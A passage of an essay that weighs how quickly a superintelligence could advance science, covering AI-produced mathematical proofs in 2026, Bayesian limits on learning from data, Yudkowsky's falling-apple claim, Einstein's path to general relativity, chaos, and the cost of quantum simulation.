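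Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard expects the rest to pass the remaining tests, but when he wrote in November, nobody had run them systematically.

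The model had received about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published roughly nine families of results for every hundred problems. This ratio is not a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and a family can contain several of them. The totals don't show whether the model failed to solve the other problems, produced answers too minor to publish, or found proofs that were already known. A field in which AI solves a tenth of the open problems and makes no headway on the rest would have a very different future from one in which the rest need only a few more hours of computation.

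OpenAI's earlier releases also left out failed attempts. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten solved problems but had not said how many others it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem, and the company announced a solution to one.

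It is also unclear how much help the model had. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

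### What outsiders have confirmed since October

On 26 October OpenAI announced a result about the mathematics behind the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles and three of the four known forces. Physicists describe those forces with Yang–Mills theory, whose predictions match experiments extremely well. But nobody had shown that the theory is mathematically consistent when worked out without approximations. Showing this is the first half of another Millennium problem. The second half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, which means that it predicts no massless particles.

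OpenAI says its model has proved the first half. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. It had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand". OpenAI chose the committee, so its check is weaker than one open to everybody, although the code is now public. The proof also does not cover much of the Standard Model, because the prize problem deals only with force fields, not with matter such as electrons and quarks.

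The best-checked result is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge announced on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how far the number of primes differs from its usual estimate. Alpöge worked with Claude to produce the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

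Researchers at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted this shorter version too. By any ordinary standard the hypothesis is now a theorem. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Institute still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

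Other claims have had less scrutiny. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. According to the Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside the team had checked it at the time. OpenAI's October announcements also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. The company released the model's output for experts to study.

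Even excluding the doubtful cases, mathematics has moved much faster than informed people expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

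### New concepts and new questions

Tao had also explained that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis because they were fairly sure a proof would require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. It is still unclear whether Alpöge's proof contains either. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", and that his own summary of Claude's contribution might make no sense. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses that stand in for parts of the Lean code.

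Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Brian Conrad of Stanford University calls it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author does not fully understand. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians really wanted to know why the hypothesis is true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." He considers a correct proof useful even before anybody understands it, which seems right, since people who study it at least know that the argument works.

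Some of the other results depended heavily on ideas that people already had. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". This fits Ord's labour explosion, which would add more researchers but not necessarily better ones. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If AI solves it soon, that will be better evidence of new ideas than the existence proof was. Experts who spoke to Scientific American also found that two of the most exciting results from OpenAI's August release used other mathematicians' recent ideas without proper citation.

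The unit distance result is better evidence of originality. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who credits AI with ingenious ideas of its own. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model's disproof has already inspired further work. Mathematicians often find new ideas by combining old ones, so a proof that builds on earlier papers can still be original.

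There is much less evidence that AI can find good new questions. Riemann, Erdős and the Clay Institute chose the famous problems, and OpenAI gave its model the other 4,000. A small piece of evidence from outside mathematics suggests that open-ended exploration may be harder. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds it was still adding concepts and finding distant connections between them, but the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. One system's behaviour is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do, but the 2026 results don't contradict this finding, because nobody asked those models to choose what mathematics should study.

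It is also unclear how much sooner AI brought a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival proof with other mathematicians months earlier. He wrote it without AI, and the draft is about 900 pages long. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people would have had a proof at about the same time without AI.

### When nature has to confirm the answer

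Mathematical proof alone cannot settle how real fluids behave, as the Navier–Stokes result shows. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so a proof that the speed becomes infinite shows that the equations can stop describing real fluids. Lean cannot check what water would actually do under those conditions. Similarly, Witten expects the Yang–Mills proof to change little about how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions had matched their measurements.

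Suppose researchers used FunSearch's loop to look for a drug against the pancreatic tumour. A language model could propose thousands of molecules, but the researchers would need a program to score them. In the cap set problem, the scoring program cannot be wrong about what counts as success, because a collection either contains a set or it doesn't. A program that predicts whether a molecule will kill tumour cells is itself a scientific theory, with errors wherever its developers lacked data. A powerful search may make those errors worse, because the highest-scoring molecules will include many that the program has overrated. Researchers would have to test the molecules on cells to find out which ones those are.

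Advocates of the fast view can argue that an AI able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis could also build a much better model of a tumour, and it might if its ability carries over. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence the proof required does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and notes that it resembles the kind needed to make AI models more capable. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI could speed up its own improvement than that it could cure a disease.

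Existing measurements can partly replace the scoring program, since a theory that contradicts the published data about the tumour fails immediately, with almost no further work. But these measurements don't distinguish between theories that fit them equally well.

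## How much can be inferred from data already collected

Two theories may seem to fit the same measurements only because nobody has worked out where their predictions differ. Once somebody does, the measurement that decides between them may already have been published. The more often that happens, the less a superintelligence would have to wait for new experiments. Yudkowsky argues in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that people overlook most of what they could infer from their observations.

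The story takes place on an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as here. One night, stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after a month and a half, leaving 4,194,304 digits, or about half a megabyte of data. The sequence almost repeats at regular intervals, which suggests a picture, and one group of theorists interprets it as a flat image of objects in five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years. Physicists infer how the objects move from the second and third pictures, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

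Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the time it had seen "the third frame of a falling apple". He says that general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, would perhaps rank below Newtonian mechanics but would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

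Yudkowsky's parable is not evidence, since he decides what the message contains and whether the physicists succeed. But even in the parable, the physicists can only narrow the possible theories by reasoning, and they need new data, though very little, to choose between those that remain. After years of work on the first picture, they are left with two theories. One is the five-dimensional space, and the other treats the picture as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Bright students who start afresh keep arriving at the same two. The physicists need only 128 bits of the second picture to decide between them, but after the third they have to make a major revision to the theory they chose.

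### What one bit can do

The theory behind the story is Bayesian inference, a rule for revising beliefs. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior, assigned before you see the evidence. After an observation, you multiply each prior by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two explanations of the pancreatic tumour start out equally likely. If the first is true, a drug has a 90% chance of killing the cells in a dish, and if the second is true, it has a 30% chance. If the cells die, the probability of the first explanation rises to 75% and that of the second falls to 25%. If the drug had a 90% chance under both explanations, their probabilities would stay the same.

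Bayes' rule does not specify where the priors should come from. Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky uses as his ideal, bases them on simplicity. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data, and a program n bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Every theory that a computer could simulate is included from the start, though simple theories begin with far more weight. No machine can carry out the method, because it would have to try infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Solomonoff induction therefore shows how much could be inferred from the data in principle, which may be far more than any real machine could infer.

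Even this ideal reasoner cannot expect one bit of data, the answer to a yes-or-no question, to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A surprising answer can eliminate more. If only one of a thousand equally likely theories predicts a flash of light, seeing the flash eliminates the other 999. But the flash will probably not come, and its absence eliminates only one theory. On average, such a test yields about a hundredth of a bit of information. A yes-or-no test yields the most information on average when both answers are equally likely.

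Each perfectly informative bit halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so about 30 bits single out one hypothesis in a billion (2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824). In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that 100 million hypotheses require 27 bits. A test worth only 20 bits would leave about a hundred of those. For comparison, four letters of ordinary text take up 32 bits, and one uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up more than seven million.

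The same arithmetic shows how much a better reasoner could save:

| Share of the remaining possibilities that each observation eliminates | Observations needed to single out one in a billion |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 30 |
| 25% | about 72 |
| 10% | about 197 |
| 1% | about 2,060 |

A reasoner who rules out half the remaining possibilities with each observation needs about a seventieth as many observations as one who rules out 1%. *Think Twice* imagines a higher intelligence learning from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. This is therefore not absurd, but it would require today's scientists to miss about 99% of what they could learn from their experiments, and nobody has measured how much they miss.

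Most bits in real data, however, are far from perfectly informative. Yudkowsky himself notes that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Seven million bits describing an apple's skin, for example, may contain nothing about the curvature of space.

### Three frames of an apple

It is possible to work out what the webcam would see. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the distances the apple has fallen in three successive frames, taken 30 to the second. The apple falls further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, and the difference is

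x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ = 9.8 m/s² × (1/30 s)² ≈ 1.1 cm

If each pixel covers 2 mm, that is about five pixels. Three frames provide only this one measurement of the apple's acceleration. Testing whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly.

At the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton are of the order of one part in a billion. A billionth of 1.1 cm is about a tenth of the width of an atom. If the AI can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel in every frame, its estimate of the acceleration is uncertain by about 5%, which is tens of millions of times larger than the relativistic correction. Averaging reduces the error only with the square root of the number of measurements, so reaching the required precision this way would take millions of years of video of falling apples. Even then the AI would learn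 nothing about relativity, because a very slightly heavier Earth would change the acceleration by the same amount.

The apple's fall therefore can't be used to decide between Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky's claim still holds because it is about proposing a theory, which can require no data. Solomonoff induction includes general relativity among its hypotheses before the first frame arrives, along with every other theory that a computer could simulate. To confirm general relativity, someone has to measure something on which it and Newton's theory disagree.

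Yudkowsky presumably means more than a place on an infinite list, which would be no achievement. *Einstein's Arrogance* sets a stricter standard, under which just singling out a theory for attention takes roughly as many bits of evidence as are needed to describe the theory. An acceleration known to within 5% supplies only a few bits. The rest would have to come from other details in the picture, such as light, shadows and the bend in a blade of grass. Yudkowsky suggests that with the bent grass, a single frame of the apple might be enough.

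### titotal's investigation and the replies

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim and accepted that the first few frames would teach an AI a great deal. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image have shifted more than points near the edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that things can speed up. But successive frames are so alike that each new one soon adds little, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More data also doesn't help if it is the wrong data. For example, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains no information about the scene in front of the camera.

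titotal's main objection is that nobody has arranged the scene to separate one cause from another. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other, yet two apples filmed together simply fall side by side. At half a metre apart, two 100-gram apples attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. To measure such a force between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a massive ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Meanwhile, theories simpler than Newton's fit the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture some 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it.

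The spaceship is a less damaging example than titotal supposes. Sauer (2004), in *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, traces the theory back to 1907, when Einstein proposed that no experiment could distinguish a uniform gravitational field from steady acceleration. He got the idea from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, as two unequal apples do when they fall side by side. The video therefore contains one of Einstein's two main clues, though in a very imprecise form, but not the other, which is that nothing can travel faster than light.

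titotal also attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. The essay takes him to mean that a superintelligence would give general relativity a "decently high likelihood", whereas he wrote only that it would be under consideration. titotal's answer is that merely writing down a theory isn't much use. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation, and what matters is whether the knowledge in the frames would let anyone achieve something.

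Some readers on the forum LessWrong argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory. Its equations are short in the right notation, and a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find them just as natural. titotal granted this for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but not for someone with only three pictures. Other readers hoped to derive relativity from optics, starting with the colours in the image and the way water drops on the apple bend light. That would be hard with a webcam, which measures colour in only three broad bands, so it cannot record a spectrum.

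A bolder reply used Solomonoff induction to argue that a few images contain, in principle, more than enough data to pick out the laws of physics. The known laws might fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while the images contain megabytes. But a program that reproduces the images must also describe a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera, which takes far more code than the laws. A program with the wrong laws but a shorter description of the scene could be shorter overall, and Solomonoff induction would then favor it. The apple and grass in titotal's essay, for example, are computer graphics, and the software that drew them used neither theory of gravity.

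One of Yudkowsky's defenders declined to defend the claim about three frames of a falling apple, saying that it might be an overstatement and that nothing important depended on it. titotal expects that an AI with all of humanity's experimental results could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did. A real superintelligence would start with those results, so past discoveries are a better guide to what it could do than the apple example.

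### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the laws were right and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and he calculated where that planet had to be. Johann Galle received Le Verrier's letter in Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune by telescope that night, within one degree of the calculated position.

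In 1859 Le Verrier showed that Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and he inferred another unseen body, or a group of them, closer to the Sun than Mercury. After an amateur astronomer reported seeing something cross the Sun's face, Le Verrier announced a new planet and named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades, but the planet does not exist.

He used the same reasoning both times. A hidden planet, Vulcan, was a sensible guess in 1859 because that kind of explanation had just succeeded. But the evidence for it came down to one number, which many theories could account for. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves forward by 43 arcseconds a century more than the pull of the other planets explains. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.)

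In 1894, for example, the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance slightly faster than Newton thought. If the force is proportional to 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², the perihelion moves forward by about πδ radians in each orbit. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so a δ of 0.00000016 produces the missing 43 arcseconds.

A superintelligence in Le Verrier's time could have listed Vulcan and Hall's exponent as possible explanations for the Mercury anomaly, and perhaps a theory of curved space, since Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry in 1854. It could also have eliminated some candidates without a telescope. Better calculations of the Moon's orbit, for example, ruled out Hall's idea. But the Mercury anomaly alone could not show whether Vulcan existed, so astronomers had to look for it.

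### Einstein's few facts

Yudkowsky's main example of how far a person can get on little evidence is Einstein, who explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. In *Einstein’s Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein hardly used data about gravity. He studied the other laws of physics, formed an idea of what such laws are like, and predicted what a law of gravity would have to be. He was still inferring from evidence, but it was evidence most people would not have thought relevant. An AI that knew every branch of science might do the same on a much larger scale.

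Einstein had few starting points. He knew that all bodies fall alike, and his own special theory of relativity (1905) implied that no influence can outrun light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. By 1907, as Sauer recounts, he had concluded from these that gravity bends light and reddens the light that leaves the Sun. Later, thinking about a rotating disc, he realised that ordinary geometry would fail on it, because measuring rods laid along the rim contract and rods laid along the diameter do not. In 1912 he asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to find the right mathematics, and Grossmann found most of it in decades-old papers by Riemann and others.

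They nearly finished that winter. One equation they considered is equivalent to the final theory in empty space, but they rejected it because they could not recover Newton's law from it for weak gravity. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) says that mistaken judgements of this kind delayed the theory by almost three years. Einstein was not waiting for any measurement during that time. A better reasoner with the same facts might have had the theory by early 1913, so the episode is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

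Einstein and Grossmann published a draft theory of gravity. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and Michele Besso used it in June 1913 to calculate the motion of Mercury's perihelion. They first got 1,821 arcseconds a century, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to the number. But they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and the formula squares that mass. The correct result was 18 arcseconds, less than half of the 43 that needed explaining. Einstein kept quiet about it and went on working on the draft theory for two years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, because falling short by 25 arcseconds was disappointing but did not refute the theory.

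Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* originally claimed that Einstein made no mistakes that he needed experimental evidence to correct. A reader objected that Einstein had pursued a wrong theory from 1913 to 1915, and that its bad result for Mercury helped to change his mind. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The reader seems to have been right, since Janssen and Renn cite a letter of November 1915 in which Einstein lists that result, 18 arcseconds, among his reasons for abandoning the theory.

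The final theory gave 43 arcseconds. Einstein got the answer within days of settling on new equations, using a method that *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) describes as virtually identical to the one in his notes with Besso. Hall had chosen his exponent to fit Mercury, but Einstein's theory had no adjustable number, so an anomaly known for more than fifty years strongly supported it. Old data can therefore help confirm a theory as well as suggest one, if the theory makes a definite prediction about something already measured.

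But Einstein could start from those few facts because earlier scientists had spent a long time collecting them and working out which ones mattered. Astronomers had to track Mercury for generations, and subtract more than 500 arcseconds a century for the pull of the other planets, to find the 43 that nobody could explain. Special relativity grew out of James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of laboratory work on electricity and magnetism.

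Einstein may also have been lucky. According to *Einstein's Arrogance*, anyone who picks the right theory out of an enormous number of possibilities must already have enough evidence to be nearly sure of it. Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Yudkowsky later answered that luck cannot explain several successes in a row, though he conceded that people remember those who reached the truth on the least evidence.

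Einstein's later career gives Hanson's objection some weight. He spent about thirty years seeking a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and failed. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) calls the method that led him to general relativity "uniquely successful". The later failure may have been due to bad luck, but it may also have been due to missing knowledge, since physicists at the time knew little about the two nuclear forces, which a complete theory would also have to cover.

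### What the archives may still contain

Nobody knows how much unused information scientific archives hold, but people keep finding discoveries in old records. Several records included Neptune before anyone identified it as a planet. The French astronomer Jérôme Lalande recorded it on two nights in May 1795 but took it for a star. He noticed that the two positions disagreed and attributed the difference to a mistake. A more suspicious reader of his notes could have discovered Neptune half a century early without any new observations.

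A more recent example comes from radio astronomy. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues searched recordings that the Parkes telescope in Australia had made six years earlier and found a burst of radio waves that lasted less than five thousandths of a second. Its higher frequencies had arrived before its lower ones, as they would after passing through a lot of thin gas, which suggested a source far outside our galaxy. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since detected thousands. An AI that could check every recording for every kind of oddity would surely find more overlooked signals like this.

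The archive was much less help in showing that the burst was real. Some astronomers doubted it, especially after the same telescope picked up similar signals that came from the Earth. In 2013 another team reported four more bursts that appeared to come from deep space, and in 2015 astronomers traced the false signals to microwave ovens at the observatory that had been opened while still running. Astronomers could not have found the further bursts or the source of the false signals by thinking harder about the 2001 recording.

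Medicine also has unused information, some of it in published papers that nobody has read together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published three years later found that it helped some patients. Language models are well suited to this kind of search because they can read far more papers than any person, but doctors still had to give patients the oil to find out whether it helped.

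For the pancreatic tumour, an AI could search gene sequences, scans and the records of many thousands of patients. Hospitals collected those records to treat people, not to test explanations. If doctors give a harsh drug mainly to their stronger patients, those patients may live longer whether or not the drug works. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not reliably for unrecorded ones. A researcher who blocks the suspected protein in a randomly chosen half of the dishes largely avoids this problem. In some other fields, the useful data do not exist. Physicists, for example, have no measurements of the particle collisions that would distinguish between their rival theories.

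An archive may therefore be most useful for choosing the next experiment. If four explanations of the tumour remain equally likely after the AI has read the archive, the bit limit implies that researchers need at least two yes-or-no results to identify the right one with confidence. Two well-chosen experiments might be enough, but researchers who tested the explanations in an arbitrary order, or with noisy methods, could need many more.

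## From a correct theory to a working recipe

Even if the two experiments succeed and everyone agrees that the tumour depends on the suspected protein, researchers still need a molecule that blocks the protein without poisoning the patient. Physics determines which molecules would do that. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists completely knew the laws underlying "the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that the equations were much too complicated to solve.

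Einstein thought the same about complicated things in general. *The Physics of Emergence* quotes him as saying that physicists must content themselves with the simplest events, because more complex ones are "beyond the power of the human intellect to reconstruct". A supporter of the fast view could point out that this describes only the human intellect. A superintelligence could calculate recipes from the laws if slow thinking and mistakes are all that stop us from solving the equations. If no intellect could solve them, it will have to make molecules and try them, as chemists do now.

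### Designing ahead

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known case for calculation in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that nobody can foresee scientific discoveries, but that engineers can work out what the known laws of nature allow, including devices that no existing tool could make. He called this designing ahead. He had in mind assemblers, molecular machines that would build things by guiding reactive molecules into place. If engineers finished their designs before the first assembler worked, new products could follow very quickly.

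A design can be right long before anyone builds it. In the late 1840s Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, but never built it. The Science Museum in London built its calculating section from his drawings, and it worked in 1991. The builders had to correct a few mistakes in the plans, but the principle was sound.

Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) draws a further lesson from the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose computer that Babbage designed in the 1830s. Electrical relays already existed, and telegraph companies used them widely in the 1840s. If Babbage and others had searched the possible designs systematically, they might have realised that a relay computer would be fairly easy to build. A superintelligence should be very good at that kind of search. It could look for designs that people could build with existing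 tools. This would partly answer an objection that Freitas and Merkle discuss, that a design speeds nothing up until someone can build it.

Some large machines have also worked on their first run because the theory was good. Fermi's 1942 reactor started when the pile reached almost exactly the size he had predicted. But his team had first built about thirty smaller piles to measure how neutrons behaved in the actual graphite and uranium. The first full-size reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up in September 1944 and shut itself down within hours. The theory of the chain reaction was correct, but nobody had known that one of its products, xenon-135, absorbs neutrons extremely well. The reactor could be made to work only because cautious engineers had given it 2,004 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design.

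Hanford is a fair example of what designing ahead can achieve. The physical laws were right and the reactor nearly worked, but one substance had a property that nobody had measured, and it caused the problem. A superintelligence might have calculated that property from the laws, if the calculation was feasible.

### A thousandfold better measurement

Some calculations fail even when the laws are very simple. In a chaotic system, any small error in what you know about the starting state grows exponentially. If the error begins at δ₀ and multiplies by e (about 2.7) in each characteristic time τ, then after a time t it has grown to

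δ(t) = δ₀ e^(t/τ)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the length of the forecast:

T = τ ln(Δ/δ₀)

If you measure the starting state a thousand times more precisely, δ₀ shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the forecast length T grows by τ ln 1,000, or about 6.9τ. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9τ. Doubling the length of a forecast therefore requires squaring the precision, for example from one part in a thousand to one in a million. Doubling it again requires one part in a trillion.

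AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* applies this to a ball bouncing between three round disks on a frictionless board. The ball's path follows from school geometry, but uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres, roughly the width of the ball. Nobody can launch a ball more precisely than to within an atom's width, so 12 bounces is the most anyone can plan. Making the launch a thousand times more precise, if it were possible, would add about four more bounces.

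AI Impacts' companion essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, points out that a task can leave little room to improve on human ability either because it is so easy that people already do it perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is too hard for any intelligence to do well, like long-range pinball.

How much this matters depends on τ. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but their τ is about five million years, so astronomers can still calculate eclipses centuries ahead. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* puts the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. The formula overestimates how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms.

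### The cost of exact quantum mechanics

The equations Dirac had in mind are hard to solve for another reason. In quantum mechanics, you can't describe a group of particles by describing each one separately. If each particle can be in two states, a group of n can be in 2ⁿ combinations, and an exact description generally needs a number for every combination. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers, which fill some 18 million gigabytes of memory. Three hundred need about 10⁹⁰, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only ten more particles. The protein in the tumour has thousands of atoms and several times as many electrons.

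Chemists get round this by working with the density of the electrons instead of the exact description. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a molecule's lowest energy depends only on its electron density at each point in space. The density is a function of three coordinates, however many electrons there are, and the usual calculations based on it take about eight times as long when the molecule doubles in size. But nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so chemists use approximations.

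The remaining error can be serious for drugs, because how tightly a molecule binds to a protein depends exponentially on the binding energy. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than 2% of the energy of an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms, makes the predicted binding strength wrong by a factor of ten. Thinking could help a great deal here, because a superintelligence might find much better approximations. Quantum computers may help too, since the number of components they need grows only in proportion to the number of particles. But the lowest-energy states of some molecules would probably be hard to find even with a quantum computer.

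The length of the process being simulated also adds to the computation. A program that simulates moving atoms has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold therefore requires about a trillion steps, each covering every atom of the protein and the water around it.

### Processes with no short cut

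Skipping the trillion steps and going straight to the final shape would take much less computation. Wolfram argues that for many processes such a shortcut is impossible, a property he calls computational irreducibility. He regards everything that happens in nature as a computation, and holds that brains and AI systems can't do more sophisticated computations than the ones they are trying to predict. They can skip steps only in what he calls pockets of reducibility, where a system has some regularity to exploit. For example, a formula can give a planet's position next year without anyone having to calculate its orbit day by day.

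Wolfram's usual example of the opposite is Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell turns black or white according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, it produces a pattern so irregular that nobody has a formula for it. To see whether AI could do better, Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of how a cellular automaton develops. The network continued the simple parts of the patterns correctly but usually got the details of the complicated parts wrong. Another network had the same successes and failures with the motion of three bodies orbiting one another.

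These experiments are weak evidence about superintelligence. The first network had about 800,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, and its failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Irreducibility is also hard to prove for any particular system. In 2019 Wolfram himself offered a prize for settling whether the middle column of Rule 30 has a shortcut.

Even where he is right, irreducibility only rules out skipping steps. A computer may still run through them faster than nature does. A laptop can compute a thousand years of planetary motion in seconds, but simulating every atom of a folding protein takes far longer than the folding itself, so it is quicker to make the protein and look at it.

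### "More Is Different"

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) explains why people who know the basic laws may not even know what to calculate. Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys electrodynamics and quantum theory, but denied that anyone could therefore "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles develop properties that small ones lack, and he thought that finding the laws of those properties took as much inspiration as finding the basic laws.

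One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen tunnels through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule's stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image. Phosphine, which is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often, and sugar, with about 40 atoms, never does. The equations are symmetrical between left and right for all three molecules, yet the sugar that living things make all has the same handedness. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from quantum mechanics without picturing a pyramid, even though none of its stationary states has that shape.

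Superconductivity, in which some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold, shows how long it can take to find the missing idea. Physicists explained it in 1957, thirty years after they had every basic law they needed, and after Einstein, Niels Bohr and Richard Feynman had all tried and failed.

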